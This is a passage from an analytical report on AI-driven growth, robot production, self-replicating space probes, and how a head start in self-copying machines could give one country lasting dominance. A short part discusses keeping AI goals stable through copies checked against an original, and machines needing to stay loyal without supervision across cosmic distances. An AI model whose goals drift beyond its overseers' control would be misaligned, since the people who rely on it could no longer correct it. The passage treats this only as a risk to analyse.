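Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loop to be slower than the loop inside AI research, because it requires building machines, and they leave it out of their main calculation. But they point out that a small version is already running, since an AI company with a better model earns more and buys more chips.

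### Weak links

The formula K^α assumes that plentiful machines can make up for scarce human work fairly well. Charles Jones doubts this in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He accepts that machines may one day do everything people can do and that growth may then accelerate, but he expects "weak links" to slow the acceleration. For example, a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide which matrix to invert even though the computer inverts it almost instantly.

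Tasks done by people can limit output by the same arithmetic as slow experiments limit research. If people do half of the tasks and can't change jobs, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, making machines ten times as productive raises output 1.8-fold. Further improvements in the machines can't raise output to more than twice its original level.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure this in American data. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, while machines kept getting better at those tasks, 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Most progress came from giving machines new tasks, which means that for self-improving AI, doing more kinds of work matters much more than getting better at the same ones. The estimate depends on what they call a "heroic measurement",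 in which they asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks companies had automated in each year.

Their forecasts vary widely. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, when machines have taken over the last weak links. The figures have changed between drafts. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an earlier version in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, reports a fastest scenario with 13% growth by 2040, and replies that at least 30% is more likely because automation will come sooner. So the two sides agree on much of the mechanism and disagree mainly about how soon machines will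 take over the remaining tasks.

Many economists expect AI to have only a modest effect on growth over the next decade or two. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws that conclusion from Jones's article, while accepting that AI will keep improving very rapidly. Much of the work in a modern economy is hard to automate. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, copywriters, whose work AI already does fluently, make up about 0.17% of the American workforce, while health care workers make up 13% and account for about 18% of output.

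As machines make some things cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on everything else. A family might spend half its income on manufactured goods and half on care, teaching and other human work. If goods become 20 times cheaper and the family buys the same amount, they take only 2.5% of its income. It can spend the other 97.5% on human work, but there are no more nurses or teachers than before, so their services mostly become more expensive. Growth in total income would look modest, because nearly all spending would go to the part of the economy that had hardly changed.

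Yet this family has reached post-scarcity in material goods. Jones's argument is therefore a much better objection to predictions of explosive growth in total income than to predictions of cheap goods. Binder measures physical output rather than income, partly because prices would change too much for dollar totals to be meaningful. Whether machines can replace doctors or babysitters then doesn't affect how fast factories can multiply.

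Tasks that only people can do would limit factory production, as they do AI research. Binder argues that if people had to do one task in 20, production could still grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour, which is enough for the tenfold target. If they had to do one in five, production could grow only fivefold, short of the target, until machines could do more of the tasks.

### Energy, materials and permission

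Minerals are unlikely to stop the loop soon. Binder estimates that mining makes up about 1% of output, so even large increases in its costs would slow growth only a little. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. At today's production costs, an economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take close to two years to double instead of one.

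If humanity's energy use doubled with output every year, after about 12 years it would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. This limit matters for unlimited growth but hardly at all for post-scarcity, since the tenfold target takes only three or four doublings.

Trammell and Korinek also consider the case where natural resources keep their current small weight in production, about 5%. Full automation then raises long-run growth from 1.5 times the rate of technological progress to 20 times that rate. With progress of 1% a year, the economy would grow by 20% a year instead of 1.5%. In this case, growth eventually stops unless technology keeps improving, because machines can't multiply forever on a fixed amount of land.

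Governments could refuse to allow an industrial explosion, but Binder thinks they would only slow it, because robot factories could work almost anywhere and any country that banned them would fall behind its neighbours. This argument is plausible for factories that can move, but less convincing for abundance in places where people already live. Many cities have restricted house building for decades, even though new homes there sell for far more than they cost to build, and cheaper construction would not change who votes on the permits.

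### The physical loop in 2026

So far, the fastest growth is in chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total computing power of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult* describes a study that values the AI sector's output at about $250 billion in 2025. Adjusted for quality, that output was growing by roughly 2,600% a year, but prices for a given level of ability fell almost as fast, so revenue grew only moderately. The data-centre building boom was still too small to raise total economic output much.

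Robots are at a much earlier stage. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* gives these estimates for 2025:

| Type of robot | Produced in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arm | 570,000 | 8 years |

Humanoid robot production is growing fast, but Epoch AI warns that the growth starts from a tiny and unusual base. If production did double every six months for five years, factories would make about 16 million humanoids in 2030, still far fewer than the number of people who work in industry. Robot arms have spread slowly, even though they have been strong and precise for half a century, because an engineer had to program every movement in advance. If that was the real obstacle, better AI could remove it quickly.

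Epoch AI also looked at how much sudden demand has sped up production in the past, for example during the Second World War. In the most comparable cases growth became 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast, which would let factories with ordinary human staff double their output of four-legged robots in five to eight months. Output of a single product can easily grow that fast by drawing workers and materials from the rest of the economy, but a whole economy can't grow that way.

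None of these figures yet shows machines making machines without people. Money from AI buys chips, but people build the chip factories, the power lines and nearly all the robots. Trammell and Korinek report little evidence of a growth explosion driven by machines, based on updating earlier tests to 2025 and examining the supply chains for robots and computers. The share of robot-making work that robots do is a more important figure to watch than the number of robots.

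### Who receives the output

In Trammell and Korinek's models, full automation of production nearly always pushes workers' share of income towards zero, because almost all of the extra output goes to whoever owns the machines. Wages still rise if people remain even slightly different from robots, because people then become more valuable as robots multiply. If robots can replace people perfectly and both need scarce land, wages fall towards zero. Some human work may keep its price because customers want a person to do it, as in childcare, sport or religious services.

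A tenfold rise in output does not guarantee that workers gain anything. Workers now receive about two-thirds of income. If their share fell to 5% while output rose tenfold, their total wages would be a quarter lower than today, even though the economy could give everyone the life of a wealthy American. But sharing would cost the owners relatively little, since a 10% tax on that output would raise as much as the whole economy produces now.

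Binder doubts that governments would feel any need to impose one. States have depended on their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and rulers who live on oil revenue already find it easier to ignore their people. Machines that did all the work and fighting would put every government in that position. Political choices could then keep most people poor even if robots were plentiful.

### What self-improvement would add

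Trammell and Korinek describe what happens if machines also get better at building machines. The number of machines might double in the first year, triple in the second and quadruple in the third. If that pattern continued, there would be about 40 million times as many after ten years, compared with about 1,000 times as many if the number had only doubled each year.

| Growth in the number of machines | If they only copy themselves | If they also improve |
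|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 1,000-fold | 10 years | 5.2 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 20 years | 8.5 years |

For the tenfold target, self-improvement saves about 11 months. It makes a large difference only to growth far beyond what ordinary consumption requires. Post-scarcity is therefore possible without self-improving AI, provided that somebody develops machines able to do the physical work. Once those machines exist, copying them contributes more to abundance than self-improvement does.

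Self-improvement could still matter a great deal before that point by bringing forward the date when such machines exist. Binder considers both 2030 and 2050 possible for AI that can do all cognitive work, and a difference of 20 years is much greater than anything in the first row of the table. Researchers estimate r for AI software to try to work out how much of that difference depends on self-improvement. Even once such AI existed, abundance would come only after the robots and power stations had been built and the first few doublings had taken place.

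Without such machines, ordinary growth might still produce abundance, but slowly. At 2% a year, the American rate for the past 150 years, income per person rises tenfold in about 116 years. That assumes research continues to sustain this rate. In Jones's Empty Planet model, where the population shrinks, income per person levels off at less than twice today's.

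## Space expansion

Spreading to other stars means crossing far greater distances than settling the solar system. Spacecraft already reach Mars in about seven months, and a radio message takes at most 22 minutes. The nearest star after the Sun is 4.2 light years away. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, left Earth in 1977 and is now about one light day away. At that rate, it would need about 76,000 years to travel as far as the nearest star. People might therefore settle Mars within decades and still not reach another star for thousands of years.

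### The Moon and Mars in 2026

Launch prices have already fallen a long way without self-improving AI. Carrying a kilogram into low orbit cost roughly $50,000 on the Space Shuttle and about $3,000 on SpaceX's Falcon 9, at early-2020s list prices. SpaceX wants to cut the cost much further with Starship, a far larger rocket, by reusing both stages.

Suppose each settler on Mars needs 10 tonnes of housing, food and machinery, and landing each tonne requires lifting five tonnes into orbit. At $3,000 a kilogram, the launches would cost $150 million per settler. At $100 a kilogram, they would cost $5 million. A government could pay that for a few thousand people, but most families could not afford it.

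By October 2026 Starship had reached orbit. But the space journalist Andrew Jones (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, writes that it still had major capabilities to demonstrate before it could fly complete missions to the Moon or Mars. The plans of SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, changed several times during the year:

| Date of statement | Moon | Mars |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | A city in less than 10 years | A city in more than 20 years |
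| July 2026 | Tens of thousands of people within 10 years | First people within 5 years, thousands within 10 to 12 |
| December 2026 | A Starship landing in late 2028 | A landing without a crew in 5 to 6 years |

The February and December dates come from Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026), and the July dates from TMTPost's *马斯克绘太空蓝图*. Within five months, Musk went from expecting people on Mars in five years to hoping for an empty ship there in about the same time. He admitted in July that the figure for the Moon was rather outrageous, since only about a dozen people have ever been there (Folk, 2026, *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*).

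AI could design better ships, but planetary orbits would still limit how often engineers could test them on Mars. Earth and Mars line up for an efficient flight only about every 26 months, so engineers who wanted to learn from each landing before the next would get about nine attempts in 20 years. They could send several designs at once. Repeated tests would be much faster on the Moon, which is only three days away.

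### Probes that build more probes

In the late 1940s John von Neumann worked out in theory how a machine could build a copy of itself. In 1980 Robert Freitas turned the idea into a detailed design for an interstellar probe, and the physicist Frank Tipler argued that any advanced civilisation would explore the galaxy this way. The probe repeats four steps:

1. It arrives at a star and slows down.
2. It mines an asteroid or a moon.
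3. It builds a factory that makes copies of the probe.
4. It launches the copies to other stars.

*Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) describes the probe as a collection of different machines that can together rebuild the whole set. Freitas's probe would weigh about 10 million tonnes with its fuel, and its factory would make one new probe every 500 years. If the machines first spent longer building a bigger factory, they could make 1,000 probes at a time.

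The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars. If each probe builds a factory that makes 1,000 more probes, the fourth generation will have a trillion (1,000⁴), enough for every star. The people who launch the first probe pay only for that one. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) cites estimates that probes could fill the galaxy in 4 million to 300 million years.

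Such probes would also need a limit on copying. According to *Cosmological thinking* (2010), Carl Sagan and William Newman objected to Tipler that if one probe's descendants kept multiplying exponentially, they would turn the galaxy's entire mass into copies of the probe within 2 million years. Errors could damage the limit or the probes' machinery, and *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) suggests that such errors could explain why nobody has found an alien probe in our solar system. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) argues that spreading might be almost as hard for probes as it is for living species.

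Nobody has come close to building a self-replicating probe. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) states that the only self-replicating hardware so far consists of self-assembling systems, which are very far from a machine that can copy itself from an asteroid's raw material.

### Eternity in Six Hours

The best-known calculation of how far such probes could go is by Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*. They wanted to know whether humanity could start to settle every galaxy it can still reach, using only physics that scientists already understand. Their plan has five steps:

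1. Robots build one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and start mining the planet.
2. They turn the material into solar collectors that orbit the Sun, a structure called a Dyson swarm. The collectors send power back to Mercury, so the mining speeds up.
3. The swarm powers magnetic or laser launchers, which accelerate the probes.
4. Each probe coasts to its galaxy and uses a rocket to slow down.
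5. It lands, probably on an asteroid, and starts to build more probes. These then spread through the galaxy.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume it takes five years to turn each batch of material into working collectors. On that assumption, the robots would use up Mercury in 31 years and do most of the mining in the last four.

The part of the probe that copies itself, the replicator, would weigh 30 grams. This sounds absurdly small, but they point out that an acorn can weigh one gram and builds an oak tree. The launch mass depends on the rocket, and so does the speed:

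| Rocket for slowing down | Launch mass | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Probes launched | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours |

The last column assumes that the swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into useful power and that the launchers waste half of that power. The paper's title comes from the fusion version. Antimatter probes travel at 99% of light speed, where a dust grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade, so they need 40 launches per galaxy instead of two.

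The six-hour estimate depends heavily on the replicator weighing only 30 grams. If it weighed 500 tonnes, as in Freitas's design, the same launches would take between 938 and 11,400 years of the swarm's power. Armstrong and Sandberg admit that the rockets are another weak point. Their rocket equation implies that a fission engine half as efficient would raise the launch mass from about 31 tonnes to nearly 10,000.

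Reaching the stars in our own galaxy is much easier because the probes can fly more slowly. At 10% of light speed, the same equation gives a launch mass of about 6,000 tonnes for the 500-tonne replicator. Launching it would take roughly as much energy as humanity now uses in nine years. An economy ten times as large as today's could supply that in a year without dismantling any planets.

### What people would have to invent

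Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people can eventually copy anything that exists in nature and that machines can do any task people can do. They expect self-copying machines and AI "within the next few millennia", so their argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. It doesn't depend on AI smarter than people either, and Freitas's probe design needed only basic AI. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a ship with human couples, life support and a factory would also count as a self-replicating probe, though it would weigh thousands of tons and probably have serious social problems.

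| Part of the plan | Still to invent, or only to build? |
|---|---|
| Solar collectors in orbit | Mostly to build, since satellites already run on solar panels |
| A small mine on Mercury | Mostly to build; Armstrong and Sandberg think a major government could do it now at great expense |
| Storage for the blueprints | Mostly to build, since DNA can already hold data densely enough |
| A factory that copies itself without people | To invent |
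| A launcher that reaches a large fraction of light speed | To invent, though the physics is known |
| A rocket that can stop the probe | To invent; physicists have made only billionths of a gram of antimatter |
| Machines that still work after millions or billions of years | To invent |

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture implies that human researchers would eventually solve every one of these problems that physics allows. The most important is building a self-copying factory, which extends the robot factories that would make goods cheap on Earth. It must also work without spare parts or repair crews from home.

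### What a century of delay costs

The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a probe travelling at half the speed of light would take 200,000 years to cross it. If doing the research at a human pace delayed the launch by a century, the probe would finish crossing after 200,100 years, or 0.05% later. A probe that left a century late but flew at 50.025% of the speed of light would arrive at the same time as the earlier one.

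Delay causes one permanent loss, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach. A very fast probe launched today could eventually cover about 13 billion light years, and each year of waiting shortens that distance by about one light year. By a rough calculation, a century's delay would lose fewer than 100 of the 4.1 billion galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes could reach.

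On this timescale, self-improving AI makes almost no difference to how much of space people or their machines eventually settle, unless their civilisation's research ends before the first launch.

A delay of a century matters a great deal, however, to people who want to go to space themselves. *The most important thing we'll ever do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that anyone who thought space development plausible this century should now think it plausible within two decades, because AI might fit a century of growth into ten years. If a Mars city needed 100 years of progress at today's pace, readers of this report would need either such a speed-up or a much longer life to live there.

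Even with fast progress, other stars are out of reach for almost everyone alive today. According to *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, another post on the forum, it would be extremely hard to reach Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, by rocket in much less than 100 years. Someone born today could get there only with longevity medicine or a far better launcher.

### If it costs too much or nobody wants it

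These calculations assume that someone eventually leaves Earth to settle space. Mars has almost no oxygen, its surface gets more radiation than any place where people live on Earth, and a settlement there would have little to sell. Antarctica is far more comfortable and much closer, yet nobody has built a city there. *Can Humanity Escape the Earth?* considers the possibility that humanity's rapid growth will end in isolation on one planet. It also warns that this conclusion may be premature, like physicists' belief that their subject was nearly finished just before it changed completely.

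The benefits of distant probes may come too late for the people who pay for them. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* supposes that intelligent beings live for a few thousand years at most. Such beings would want probes to explore neighbouring stars but would have no reason to build ones that reproduce forever. AI could lower the cost of expanding into space without giving anyone a reason to do it. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* notes that the companies, armies or governments that control advanced AI might oppose settling space or consider it outside their job.

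Armstrong and Sandberg reply that space expansion would be avoided only if everyone capable of it refused. A single religious movement, persecuted minority or club of space enthusiasts could start expanding once it had enough energy. Others might expand only to stop a rival from doing so first. This argument works well for cheap probes in a very rich civilisation, because one small group could afford to launch them. It is much weaker for cities on Mars, which would need decades of support from Earth.

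If expansion is so easy, though, the lack of any sign of aliens is puzzling. Tipler concluded that humans are the only intelligent species in the galaxy. Another explanation is that some obstacle stops probes everywhere, in which case it would probably stop ours too.

### How a short lead could become permanent

Self-improvement matters much more for who settles space than for how much of it they settle. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* argues that a country or company that took the rest could outgrow all others without fighting them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this to Russia, which expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly by using better weapons. Russia later lost its technological lead but kept most of the land.

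Self-copying machines make a head start more valuable. Suppose two countries begin with robot industries of the same size, one slightly later than the other. Both industries double at the same rate, and each claims whatever material it reaches first until none is left. The leader's final share would be:

| Head start | Industry doubles every year | Industry doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 51% | 67% |
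| 4 months | 56% | 94% |
| 1 year | 67% | 99.98% |
| 5 years | 97% | Practically everything |

The United States launched its first satellite four months after the Soviet Union, and the delay hardly mattered in the long run. If the race had involved machines that doubled in number every month, the United States would have lost nearly everything through the same delay. A fast intelligence explosion could change both variables in this table by giving one country a longer head start and helping it invent machines that copy themselves faster.

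Davidson describes a related mechanism in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If all economies grow at the same steady percentage, their relative sizes stay the same. But if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the largest one grows fastest and eventually produces more than 99% of the world's output. The United States has only about a quarter of world output, however, so the other countries could outgrow it by trading among themselves. A leader would need more than half of world output, and Davidson thinks AI could plausibly get a country there.

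The lead would then have to last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. An attacker 100 light years away can't know what defences will exist when its weapons arrive, and must then wait another century to learn whether the attack worked. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* concludes that whoever first received each star system could, in principle, keep it indefinitely.

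Governments have rarely kept the same aims for long, because rulers die and their successors disagree with them. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill explains how a government could make its aims last longer by training an AI to enforce a constitution, storing copies of the AI in many places, and regularly using the original to check that later versions had not changed their goals. Rulers who didn't age could also stay in power.

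### Could rivals stop it?

Davidson's main reason for doubting that one country could outgrow the rest of the world is that rivals would catch up by copying. The leader has to make each discovery, while others can take apart its robots or train their own models on its AI's answers. Most of the world's factories are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a great deal by helping, for example, German companies build robots in Germany. Davidson therefore thinks a country could outgrow the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, the LessWrong copy of the essay, replies that leaks and spying would become much rarer once AI did all the secret work, because no human employee would know anything worth stealing.

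*3 stages of competition for the long term future* estimates that competition on Earth will decide about 70% of the long-term future, competition for the Sun's energy about 30%, and the race to other stars almost nothing. In its model, a country that started collecting the Sun's energy four years late would have to invest 80 times as much to catch up. It also suggests that a company could pass off the early stages as ordinary asteroid mining. One commenter replies that rivals with the same technology would not wait even a year to use it. Another says that today's research on space manufacturing is as far from self-copying factories as a medieval blacksmith's workshop is from a modern gigafactory, and that closing the gap quickly would take a programme larger than Apollo, which would be impossible to hide.

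One country might not need space to dominate. In the same discussion, Davidson guesses that the economy could grow so much on Earth that the leading country would be far ahead before it left the planet. In the essay, he adds that resources in space would create a new dominant power only if a modest lead let a country take nearly all of them. Otherwise, they would mainly help a country that was already dominant stay that way.

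Distance does little to weaken control inside the solar system, where light takes about four hours to reach Neptune, but it matters much more between stars. An order sent across the galaxy takes 100,000 years to arrive, and colonies that are easy to defend can resist even the government that founded them. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* therefore considers a central galactic authority extremely unlikely. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for settling other galaxies would reduce this problem, since at most two rounds of settlement separate any colony from its origin, leaving few chances for its aims to change. But because other galaxies are so far away, control would then depend on machines staying loyal without supervision for millions or even billions of years.

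The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 offers some protection by barring countries from claiming territory in space. Project Ploughshares' *Freedom in outer space at risk* compares this to international waters. But fishing boats can keep what they catch there, and American law similarly lets companies own what they mine from asteroids. A company could therefore turn one asteroid after another into solar collectors without claiming any territory.

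Forethought suggests delaying the use of these resources to keep humanity's options open. In *Space governance*, 80,000 Hours doubts that enough countries and companies would agree to a serious delay, and recommends settling the rules for property and weapons in advance. A clear rule would also help rivals recognise a violation while they were still strong enough to stop it, and they might have less than a year to do so if the number of machines doubled every month.
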